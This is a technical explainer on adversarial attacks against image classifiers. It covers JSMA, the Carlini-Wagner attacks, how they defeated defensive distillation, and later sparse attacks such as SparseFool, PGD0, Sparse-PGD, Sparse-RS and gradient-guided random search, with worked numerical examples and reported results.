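Sᵢ = aᵢ·|bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise.

An input value scores above zero only if increasing it would raise the target's score and lower the total of the others. Here is the calculation for three inputs:

| Input | Target derivative | Sum for the other classes | Saliency score |
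|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The attack would choose input 2. Input 1 raises the target's score faster but hardly lowers the others. Input 3 scores zero because increasing it would lower the target's score, even though it would lower the total of the others by three times as much. A second map, with both sign conditions reversed, finds inputs to decrease.

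Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives from the logits because softmax produced extreme values that made the map less informative. With softmax probabilities, aᵢ and bᵢ would also be equal and opposite for every input, since the probabilities always add up to 1. Logits have no such constraint, so the map needs two separate sign conditions because one pixel can raise the scores of the target class and the other classes together.

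### Pairs, saturation and the stopping rule

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs. It adds the derivatives of two pixels and applies the same rule to the sums. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes, while another has −0.5 and −6, so each fails one condition. Their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both and give a score of about 26.6. Among the three inputs in the table, the best pair is 1 and 2, with a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

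JSMA sets both chosen pixels to their maximum value, which is 1 for MNIST, and removes them from the search. It then computes a new Jacobian for the altered image and picks another pair. It can't undo an earlier change, even if a later choice makes that change unnecessary. Papernot and colleagues tried smaller increases and found that the attack then had to alter more pixels. An ℓ0 limit restricts only how many pixels change, so setting a chosen pixel to its maximum counts the same as a smaller change.

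The loop ends when the network outputs the target class, when no pixels remain to search, or when the number of changed pixels reaches a cap. The cap for MNIST was 14.5% of the 784 pixels. At two pixels per step, this allows 56 steps and 112 changed pixels.

### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a LeNet network that classified 99.4% of MNIST test digits correctly. They took 30,000 digits and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong digits. JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of these 270,000 attacks. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. The average rises to 4.44% if we include the failed attacks, most of which reached the cap.

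Images were usually easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9 but hard to turn into a 1 or 7, possibly because JSMA could only add white pixels in these tests and those two digits have few. When JSMA could only darken pixels instead, its success rate fell to 64.7%.

They also asked 349 people online to read digits. Participants read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, about 90% of those with up to 112 pixels (14.29%) changed, and 71% of those with more changes. The study measured whether people could still read the digit, which is a weaker standard than not noticing the change. JSMA's perturbations look like scattered specks, and the researchers found that differences between neighbouring pixels were always larger in the adversarial images than in clean ones. A simple detector could exploit this, although they saw no reason to expect such a detector to work reliably elsewhere.

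Adding 18,000 adversarial images to the training data gave modest protection. JSMA's success rate fell by 7.2%, and its perturbations changed 37.5% more pixels on average.

### Why pairs become expensive

Each MNIST attack took less than a second, yet Yuan and colleagues describe JSMA as very slow. Image size explains most of the difference, because JSMA searches pairs of input values at every step. The 784 pixels of a digit form 306,936 pairs, and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image form about 4.7 million. An ImageNet image for the Inception v3 network has 268,203 values, which form about 36 billion pairs. That is 342 times as many values as a digit has, but 117,000 times as many pairs.

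The Jacobian itself requires much less computation. The score needs only the target class's derivatives and the sum of the other classes' derivatives, and two backward passes can compute both regardless of the number of classes.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet. When they scored single values instead of searching over pairs, its success rate fell so sharply that they recorded it as failing on every image. Researchers later developed variants to make JSMA more flexible. For example, *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) added an untargeted version and a "maximal" one, with the aim of finding adversarial images quickly and with little visible change.

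### The ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack

JSMA commits to each change as it goes. The Carlini-Wagner attacks instead adjust the whole perturbation over many steps, as the L-BFGS attack did. The ℓ2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where f is a loss that reaches zero once the network outputs the target class. The constant c now multiplies the loss, whereas in the L-BFGS attack it multiplied the distance, so here a larger c favours success over a small perturbation.

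The loss compares logits:

f(x′) = max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ).

Suppose the target's logit is 0 and the largest other logit is 2, so f is 2. As this gap narrows, f falls. The confidence parameter κ sets where f stops falling. If κ is 0, f stops at 0, when the two logits are equal, and the attack then only has the distance left to reduce. If κ is 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 5, which gives a more confident misclassification and usually a larger perturbation.

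Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after testing seven candidates on MNIST. With random target classes, it succeeded on every image with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. Computing the same margin from probabilities instead of logits reduced the success rate to 44%.

Losses based on probabilities work poorly because no single value of c suits the whole search. Between an image and its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability stays close to zero and then climbs steeply. For one probability-based loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one. The search therefore needs a c of about a million to start moving. Once the gradient grows, a constant that large makes the distance term negligible, and the search moves in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest.

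The Carlini-Wagner attack differs from the L-BFGS attack in its loss and in how it solves the optimization problem. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls the loss the only difference, which is true of the problem as the review writes it.

### Valid pixels and the choice of c

To satisfy the box constraint, the attack writes each pixel of the altered image as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

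and searches over wᵢ, which can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives 0.5, a w of 2 gives 0.98, and a w of −2 gives 0.02. The attack can then use any ordinary optimiser, and Carlini and Wagner settled on Adam, which adapts its step sizes and carries momentum from one step to the next.

The main argument for the change of variable was that clipping the pixels after each step can disrupt an optimiser with momentum. But in the MNIST test, clipping did just as well, with an average perturbation length of 3.41 against 3.47 for the change of variable. Building the clipping into the loss did worse, at 4.11, because a pixel that goes past its limit then has a zero gradient, which gives the optimiser no information for bringing it back.

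The attack then runs a binary search for the smallest c that succeeds, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. On MNIST, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, and those with c above 1 always did but with larger perturbations. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one from any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

The Carlini-Wagner attack takes much more computation than FGSM, which needs only one gradient per image. When comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image. 1,000 steps per round usually came within 5% of the final result, so they could have used far fewer. The CleverHans report suggests fixing c to save time.

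Carlini and Wagner rounded every finished image to 8-bit values. When rounding undid the attack, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until it worked again, and this repair never failed.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

Gradient descent can't minimise ℓ0 directly, because changing a pixel slightly more or slightly less leaves the count the same. The ℓ0 attack therefore uses the ℓ2 attack as a tool for finding pixels it can do without:

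1. Run the ℓ2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributes by multiplying its change by the gradient of f for that pixel.
3. Restore the pixel that contributes least to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Run the ℓ2 attack again on the remaining pixels, and repeat until it fails.

The attack returns the last successful image. Suppose three pixels have changed by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and each unit of change lowers f by 2, 4 and 0.5 respectively. Their contributions are then 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The attack freezes the third pixel because it contributes least, even though the second pixel changed less. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change would be simpler, but Carlini and Wagner found that it led to about 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

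Each run of the ℓ2 attack starts from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one, so it needs far fewer steps than a fresh attack. Each run also starts with a very low value of c, such as 0.0001, and doubles it until the ℓ2 attack succeeds. If c passes a fixed limit, the ℓ2 attack counts as a failure and the freezing stops.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is greedy, like JSMA. It ends with a set of pixels that it can't reduce further, but a smaller set may exist that includes a pixel it removed early on. Its advantage over JSMA is that the remaining pixels can take new values after every removal, whereas JSMA leaves each chosen pixel at its maximum. It also doesn't search over pairs of pixels, so it can run on ImageNet. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it changed fewer pixels than JSMA on average. On colour images, they count changed pixels, while JSMA counts changed colour-channel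 values.

The ℓ∞ version has a different difficulty, because a penalty on the ℓ∞ norm acts only on the largest entry. If two entries are 0.50 and 0.49, a gradient step shrinks the 0.50 and may let the 0.49 grow past it. The next step does the reverse, and the search keeps alternating between the two. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with the total amount by which entries exceed a threshold τ, so the penalty acts on every entry above τ. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the attack gets all the entries below it, and the search ends when the attack can't. On ImageNet, the attack could produce any chosen class by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

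### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner developed these attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that appeared to stop JSMA almost completely. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted it from distillation, a technique for training a small network to imitate a large one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size instead.

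Both networks train with a softmax that divides the logits by the same temperature T. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 10. The first network learns from the ordinary labels. The second learns from the first network's probabilities, so a badly written 7 might be labeled "60% a 7, 40% a 1". The defender sets T back to 1 before using the second network. The researchers expected the softer labels to discourage overconfidence and make the network less sensitive to small changes in the input.

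In their tests, JSMA could change up to 112 features per image. At T = 100, distillation cut its success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 points. Distillation also shrank the gradients that attackers use by factors of up to 10³⁰, which the researchers took as evidence of a smoother network. They argued that even an attacker who knew about the defence had no clear way to adapt to it. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also resisted FGSM.

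### Why the attacks had failed

The tiny gradients came from the change of temperature. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1, logits this large usually make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as in the earlier example of a network that multiplied its logits by 1,000. The defence masked gradients, and L-BFGS worked again once it used the logit-based loss.

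JSMA should have avoided this problem because it uses logits. But Papernot and colleagues had switched to softmax probabilities when they attacked the distilled networks, as Carlini and Wagner learned by asking them. The original logit version also failed, because it gives every logit the same weight, even those of classes with no chance of being predicted. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, although the increase for the least likely class has almost no effect on the probabilities.

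Carlini and Wagner say that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits, but it must also have changed the logits relative to one another. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies every derivative by 100, leaving the signs and the ranking of the pairs unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner blame DeepFool's failure against distilled networks on vanishing gradients in the softmax output, but if DeepFool works on logits, the logits' scale cancels in its projection. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists DeepFool among the attacks that can fool distilled networks. Dividing the logits by T should have restored FGSM's gradients, yet the defence still held against it, and Carlini and Wagner had no explanation.

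### Three ways past the defence

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation with a small change to JSMA. They divided the logits by T and took derivatives of the resulting probabilities. They also ranked pixels by aᵢ − bᵢ instead of the product, and scored them one at a time. Because probabilities add up to 1, changing a pixel to raise the target's probability also lowers the total of the others, so the two sign conditions become one and pairs are no longer needed. On a distilled MNIST network with T = 100, the modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels, but the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the modifications for distilled networks.

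The three Carlini-Wagner attacks needed no modification and succeeded on every image. If distillation multiplies the logits by 100, it also multiplies f by 100, and the search over c can compensate with a value 100 times smaller. The table gives the attacks' average perturbation sizes with random target classes.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
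|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations grew by about 80%, though they remained very small. Raising the distillation temperature did not help. Across MNIST networks with temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and average ℓ2 distance was −0.05, even though JSMA's success rate fell steeply over the same range.

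In the third method, Carlini and Wagner built adversarial images on an ordinary network and tested them on the distilled one, so they needed no gradients from the distilled network. Images that only just cross the first network's boundary often don't transfer to another network, so they raised κ to get more confident errors. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all the images transferred at κ = 20. The distilled network required κ = 40, at which the success rate reached 100%.

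### How this changed the testing of defences

Papernot and colleagues had tested their defence with a strong published attack, and the attack's success rate had fallen to almost nothing. Carlini and Wagner's two papers showed that such a result can mean little when nobody knows why the attack fails. They asked designers to find the reason and to argue that a modified attack would fail as well. They also recommended running a powerful attack directly on the defended network, and checking that high-confidence adversarial images from an undefended network don't transfer to it. The transfer test is particularly useful against gradient masking, because a defence can't hide the gradients of a network that the attacker trained.

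*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant to address its weaknesses. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested a group of new defences by attacking them. The Carlini-Wagner attack became a common benchmark, as "Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness" notes.

A defence that stops the ℓ2 attack may not stop the ℓ0 attack. In 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* advised defenders to concentrate on the ℓ2 attack because stopping it would also stop the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ attacks. For ℓ0, this holds if the ℓ2 attack finds no adversarial image at any distance, since the ℓ0 attack can't begin without one, but most defences only make the necessary perturbation longer. A network that withstands every perturbation up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 can still fail when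 an attacker changes a single pixel value from 0 to 1, because that change has an ℓ2 length of 1.

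## How do later sparse attacks build on DeepFool and PGD?

JSMA can't run on ImageNet, and the ℓ0 Carlini-Wagner attack repeats an ℓ2 attack after every pixel it removes. Several later sparse attacks borrow from faster dense methods. SparseFool uses DeepFool to locate the decision boundary, while PGD0 and Sparse-PGD keep PGD's alternating gradient steps and projections. Adapting the dense methods took more than changing the norm, because limiting the number of pixels causes problems that dense attacks mostly avoid.

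### Why ℓ0 is difficult

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so an attacker who may change 20 of them has about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets to choose from. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) notes that minimising ℓ0 is in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. If the classifier were linear, the attacker would not need to search these sets, but could calculate the most that each input value can contribute and change the values with the largest contributions first. In a deep network, a pixel's contribution can depend on which others have changed, so an initial ranking may not hold later.

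The other difficulty is that a sparse attack changes each chosen pixel by a large amount, and the gradient can mispredict the effect of a large change. Suppose that changing one pixel value by v changes the margin by −2v + 3v², so the gradient at the start is −2. For a dense attack with v = 0.03, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.06, close to the true fall of 0.057. For a sparse attack with v = 1, it predicts a fall of 2, but the margin rises by 1, which makes the correct classification more secure.

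*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a general limit on this error. If v is now the change to all three colour values of a pixel, then

|true change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λ‖v‖₂²/2,

where λ limits how fast the gradient can vary as that pixel moves. Moving all three values by 8/255 gives ‖v‖₂² = 0.003, while moving them from 0 to 1 gives 3. The possible error is about 1,000 times as large.

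### The box constraint in the four-input classifier

The valid range of pixel values also matters more for sparse attacks. The linear classifier from the first section has w = (4, −2, 1, −1), and every input is 0.5. Raising b to 1.5 gives f = 2.5. Each input can move by at most 0.5 in either direction.

A dense ℓ∞ attack needs to move every input by 2.5/8, or about 0.31, which keeps them all between 0.19 and 0.81, so the box has no effect. Without the box, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation would lower the first input by 2.5/4 = 0.625, to −0.125. Clipping it to 0 removes only 2 from f and leaves the class unchanged. No other single input can remove more than 1, so at least two must change. The first and second together can remove 3, while any other pair can at best bring f to exactly zero.

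*Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou et al., 2025) describes two ways to keep pixel values within the valid range. An attack can clip invalid pixels afterwards, which makes it fail much more often, or it can change direction to stay within the range, which takes more computation.

### SparseFool finds the boundary with DeepFool

DeepFool has an ℓ1 version that changes one input value per step, so it can produce sparse perturbations. Modas and colleagues tested it on the VGG-16 network with ImageNet photographs. It fooled the network on nearly every image and changed only 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 per image. But many of the new values were outside the valid range, and clipping them reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping after every step instead of at the end did not help.

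SparseFool therefore uses DeepFool only to find out where the boundary is, and makes the sparse change separately:

1. Run ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool from the current image to reach a point near the boundary.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit difference at that point, and treat the boundary as a flat surface at right angles to it.
3. Go back to the current image, take the input value with the largest gradient entry and move it towards the surface.
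4. If the value reaches its limit first, leave it there and continue with the next largest entry until the image reaches the surface.
5. If the network still outputs the original class, repeat from the new image.

In the four-input example, step 3 lowers the first input to 0, which leaves f at 0.5. Step 4 then raises the second input by 0.25 and brings f to 0.

SparseFool takes its gradient near the boundary, which reduces DeepFool's error in direction, but its flat approximation of the boundary is still only local. A sparse change can move the image far from the point that DeepFool found, to where the real boundary has curved away, so the loop may need several rounds. Modas and colleagues got more reliable results by aiming beyond the boundary. They multiplied the distance from the image to DeepFool's point by a factor of at least 1, using 1 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10. A larger factor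 takes fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SparseFool changed a median of 1.27% of the pixels, or about 13, and took 0.69 seconds, while JSMA changed 3.91% and took 8.73 seconds. The comparison slightly disadvantages JSMA, which targeted a randomly chosen class while SparseFool targeted a nearby one. SparseFool's bigger advance was on ImageNet, where it fooled four networks on all of the 4,000 test images, changing medians of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels in 5 to 10 seconds per image. Setting the same number of randomly chosen values to 0 or 255 fooled the networks on only 10–18% of images, so the choice of pixels accounts for most of the success.

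Modas and colleagues also limited how far each pixel value could move. Raising this limit above about 25 on the 0–255 scale hardly reduced the number of changed pixels. The test covered only 100 images and one network, but it suggests that SparseFool does not usually need the extreme colours that the ℓ0 budget permits.

### Where the ℓ1 shortcut costs pixels

SparseFool minimises the ℓ1 norm on the flat surface, but the smallest ℓ1 change doesn't always alter the fewest values. Suppose the only inputs are x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.2, with weights 4 and −2 and f = 1. SparseFool starts with the larger weight and lowers x₁ to 0, its minimum, which reduces f by 0.4. It then raises x₂ by 0.3 to remove the remaining 0.6, for a total change of 0.4 over two inputs. Raising x₂ alone by 0.5 would also have reached the boundary, with a larger ℓ1 change but only one input altered.

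SparseFool also picks single colour values. If the budget counts pixels, changing the other two values of an already changed pixel uses no more of the budget, but the solver does not prioritise them.

SparseFool also doesn't let the attacker set k, the number of perturbed pixels, in advance. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that SparseFool becomes much weaker when they cut its perturbations down to a fixed number of pixels. SparseFool changes as many values as it needs to cross the decision boundary, and undoing some of those changes usually moves the image back across it.

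### PGD0 projects onto k pixels

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) adapts PGD into PGD0, which keeps a fixed budget but defines it as the maximum number of pixels that can change, k. Each iteration adds a multiple of the loss gradient, scaled so that the absolute changes add up to a fixed total. It then projects the result onto the nearest valid image that differs from the original in at most k pixels.

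The set of such images is not convex, yet this projection has an exact and quick solution. Let x be the original image, y the image after the gradient step, and z a copy of y with every value clipped to the valid range. For each pixel, PGD0 calculates

gainᵢ = ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖₂² − ‖yᵢ − zᵢ‖₂².

The gain at pixel i is how much closer the projected image gets to y if it keeps the clipped change at that pixel instead of restoring the original value. PGD0 keeps the changes at the k pixels with the largest gains and restores the rest.

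Clipping can change the ranking. Suppose the step would raise one grey pixel from 0.9 by 0.8 and another from 0.5 by 0.4. The first can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, which cuts off 0.7 of the step, so its gain is 0.8² − 0.7² = 0.15. The second can rise by the full 0.4, so its gain is 0.4² = 0.16. With k = 1, PGD0 therefore keeps the second pixel, even though the step for the first was twice as large.

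In the four-input example, a step whose absolute values sum to 2 is (−1, 0.5, −0.25, 0.25). The gains are 0.75, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625. With k = 2, the projected perturbation is (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which takes f to −0.5, so the attack succeeds in one iteration.

On a deep network, PGD0 tends to settle on its choice of pixels too early. Suppose one pixel has already changed by 0.5 and each step changes a new pixel by at most 0.1. The projection keeps the old pixel and resets the new one to its original value, so the new pixel starts from zero at every iteration and never catches up. This reset is a plausible reason why Zhong and Liu describe PGD0 as very likely to get trapped at a local maximum. Very large steps reduce the problem. *Sparse-RS* (2020) ran PGD0 on CIFAR-10 with a step that changes input values by 0.5 on average before the projection.

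PGD0 requires a separate run for each value of k, but each run takes little compute. Croce and Hein used only 20 iterations with 10 random restarts.

A restricted version of PGD0 aims to make sparse perturbations harder to see. An isolated pixel in a very different colour stands out, so this version limits each change according to how much the image varies around that pixel, both along its row and along its column. It cannot change pixels in flat areas or on straight horizontal and vertical edges. The restriction weakens the attack considerably. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD0 lowered accuracy to 7.0% with 10 pixels, while the restricted version left it at 27.6% with 100.

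### Sparse-PGD separates positions from values

Zhong and Liu avoid PGD0's reset by storing the positions and the values separately. They write the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask m holds a 1 for each of the k pixels that change and a 0 for the rest. The array p holds a proposed change for every pixel, including those that the mask leaves out.

Updating p is ordinary ℓ∞ PGD with the whole valid range as its budget.

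The mask is harder to update, because a pixel is either in it or not. Sparse-PGD therefore gives every pixel a continuous score, maps the scores to values between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, and puts the k pixels with the highest values in the mask. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask the same, so the exact gradient for that score would be zero. To avoid this, Zhong and Liu ignore the selection step when they compute the gradient. A pixel's score then rises if, under the straight-line approximation, its proposed change would raise the loss.

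With k = 2 and squeezed scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the mask contains the first two pixels. If gradient updates raise the third pixel's score above 0.7 over several iterations, that pixel replaces the second. PGD0 would have discarded that progress after every step.

The attack has two versions, which differ in how they update p. The projected version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so only the k selected pixels get new values. These updates match the image the network receives, but a pixel outside the mask keeps its old value, which may be a poor one by the time the pixel enters the mask. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by the squeezed scores. Because the scores are always positive and the update uses only the gradient's sign, every pixel's value moves at every step. This prepares pixels outside the mask for later selection, but it relies on gradients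 from an image in which those pixels are unchanged. Zhong and Liu found the two versions complementary, with the projected one better at refining a good set of pixels and the unprojected one better at exploring new sets.

Both versions can still get stuck, since the mask changes only when the order of the scores changes. If the attack has not succeeded and the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores. This restart keeps the proposed values p and changes only the positions.

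Zhong and Liu report, without explaining why, that APGD's adaptive step sizes, momentum and DLR loss brought no improvement under an ℓ0 budget. They therefore use cross-entropy and constant step sizes.

The same separation works for groups of pixels. The mask can select whole rows, columns, small patches or custom shapes such as letters, and the budget limits the number of groups. These perturbations resemble stickers on a road sign or broken lines on a screen more closely than scattered single pixels do.

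### Smooth substitutes for the count

Another approach is to replace ℓ0 with a function that has a useful gradient. As "Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss" describes it, the σ-zero attack minimises a smooth substitute of this kind. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, build their own attack, ATOS, on a substitute that shows how the idea works:

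Σᵢ (1 − exp(−δᵢ² / 2σ²)).

An unchanged value adds 0 to the sum, and a value changed by much more than σ adds almost 1. The table shows what a single changed value adds.

| Change | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With σ = 0.1, the slope of the function is 4.4 at a change of 0.05 but less than 0.001 at a change of 0.5. Gradient descent therefore pushes small changes back to zero and barely affects large ones, which is what a sparse attack needs. A large σ makes the function behave like the squared ℓ2 norm, which favours many small changes, while a small σ counts the changed values almost correctly but makes the function almost flat for most of them, so the optimiser gets no guidance.

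σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack, so it has no k to set. It also counts changed colour values, not pixels. A test that allows k pixels therefore measures something slightly different from what σ-zero minimises.

The ℓ1 norm is an older substitute for the ℓ0 norm. The elastic-net attack EAD adds an ℓ1 penalty to an ℓ2 one, and ℓ1-APGD adapts APGD to a fixed ℓ1 budget. The ℓ1 norm has the same slope for every non-zero change, so it pushes a change of 0.05 toward zero as strongly as one of 0.5. An ℓ1 budget therefore also allows dense perturbations. Zhong and Liu tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with an ℓ1 budget of 12, which lets an attacker change 12 values from 0 to 1 or all 3,072 values by about 1/255. They cite evidence that some non-sparse ℓ1 perturbations fool networks where sparser ℓ1 attacks fail. EAD and ℓ1-APGD therefore fall between the dense and the sparse attacks.

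Lin and colleagues use BIM to produce a dense perturbation, then make it sparse by optimising a loss that rewards misclassification and penalises the number of changed values. They reason that BIM changes far more values than it needs to. In one example, BIM changed 150,523 of an image's 150,528 values, while their attack changed four. Those four changes also fooled a second network that the attack had not used. The attack's designers chose this example, so it doesn't show how the attack typically performs.

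### Search without gradients

If the gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large change to the input, an attacker can make the change and measure the effect directly. This needs only the model's outputs, so it also works in the black-box setting.

The one-pixel attack does this with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of candidates, each a list of pixel positions and colours, combines them to create new ones, and keeps those that do better. Despite the name, the attacker can choose how many pixels to change. Modas and colleagues started with one and added more until the attack succeeded. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the attack changed a median of 0.15–0.2% of the pixels, or about two, far fewer than SparseFool changed. On MNIST the median was 9.43%, or about 74 pixels, compared with 1.66% for SparseFool. The attack took between 100 and 310 seconds per image, so they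 tested it on only 100 images.

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch is more systematic. It tries every pixel at each of the eight extreme colours, where red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1, and ranks these single-pixel changes by how far they push the network towards a wrong class. It then combines changes drawn at random from the top 100, strongly favouring the highest-ranked, and increases the number of pixels until the class changes. On a CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.6% of images with a median of two pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool. The ranking alone takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10, and "Sparse-RS" puts the figure for ImageNet at 401,408.

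The Sparse-RS attack skips the ranking. It starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours and repeats one move:

1. Choose some of the changed pixels at random and restore them.
2. Choose the same number of new pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
3. Query the network, and keep the new image only if the loss has improved for the attacker.

The attack first swaps a large share of the k pixels, usually 80% for robust networks. It halves this share at fixed points until it swaps one pixel at a time.

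Such a blind search can work because it keeps every improvement it finds. "Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss" illustrates this with a simplified model in which 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attacker may change 20 pixels, and the attack succeeds if at least 10 of those are helpful. A search that picks sets of pixels without any information, and moves to each new set regardless of the result, finds a successful set at most once in about 70 million steps, while one that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. The model is simpler than real networks because it assumes that the pixels' effects add up.

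### Why sparse-AutoAttack runs three attacks

Zhong and Liu combined these approaches in sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which follows AutoAttack's design. sAA runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

Combining Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS is useful because they fail on different networks. Sparse-PGD moves to each new perturbation whether or not it is better than the last, so it can fail when the gradient is a poor guide. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against Sparse-PGD, its two versions left 75–84% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 35% on one network and 61% on the other. Gradient masking is the likely explanation, since Sparse-RS does not use gradients.

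The order reversed on XCiT, an adversarially trained ImageNet network. With k = 50, XCiT still classified 40.3% of images correctly under Sparse-RS and 30.5% under the projected version of Sparse-PGD. Choosing at random among the roughly 50,000 pixels of an ImageNet image wastes many queries when the gradient could have narrowed the search.

Guarding against both kinds of failure requires more computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, one iteration of Sparse-PGD takes the equivalent of three forward passes and one query of Sparse-RS takes one. An image that survives all three attacks therefore requires the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes.

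### GRS: propose with the gradient, decide with the loss

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which aims to get both kinds of protection from one attack. Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS each have a way of proposing the next perturbation and a rule for accepting it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose perturbations and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS proposes them at random and accepts only improvements. GRS combines Sparse-PGD's use of the gradient with Sparse-RS's acceptance rule.

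The researchers first measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of adding or removing a single pixel. They ran a search of this kind on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks and stopped it partway. They then used forward passes to measure the true effect of adding each pixel outside the current set and of removing each pixel in it, and compared these effects with the predictions. The table gives the correlations shortly before step 1,000, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 no relationship.

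| Networks | Effect of adding a pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Two trained against Sparse-PGD | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Four robust ImageNet | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Standard ImageNet | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |

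The gradient's predictions for adding a pixel are poor on every network, and on those trained against Sparse-PGD they are in the wrong direction. They can be least reliable where the gradient is largest. On two robust ImageNet networks, the predicted effect of adding any of the top 0.1% of pixels was to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05. This is the error described at the start of this section, measured on real networks. On ImageNet, the gradient is much better for choosing which pixels to remove.

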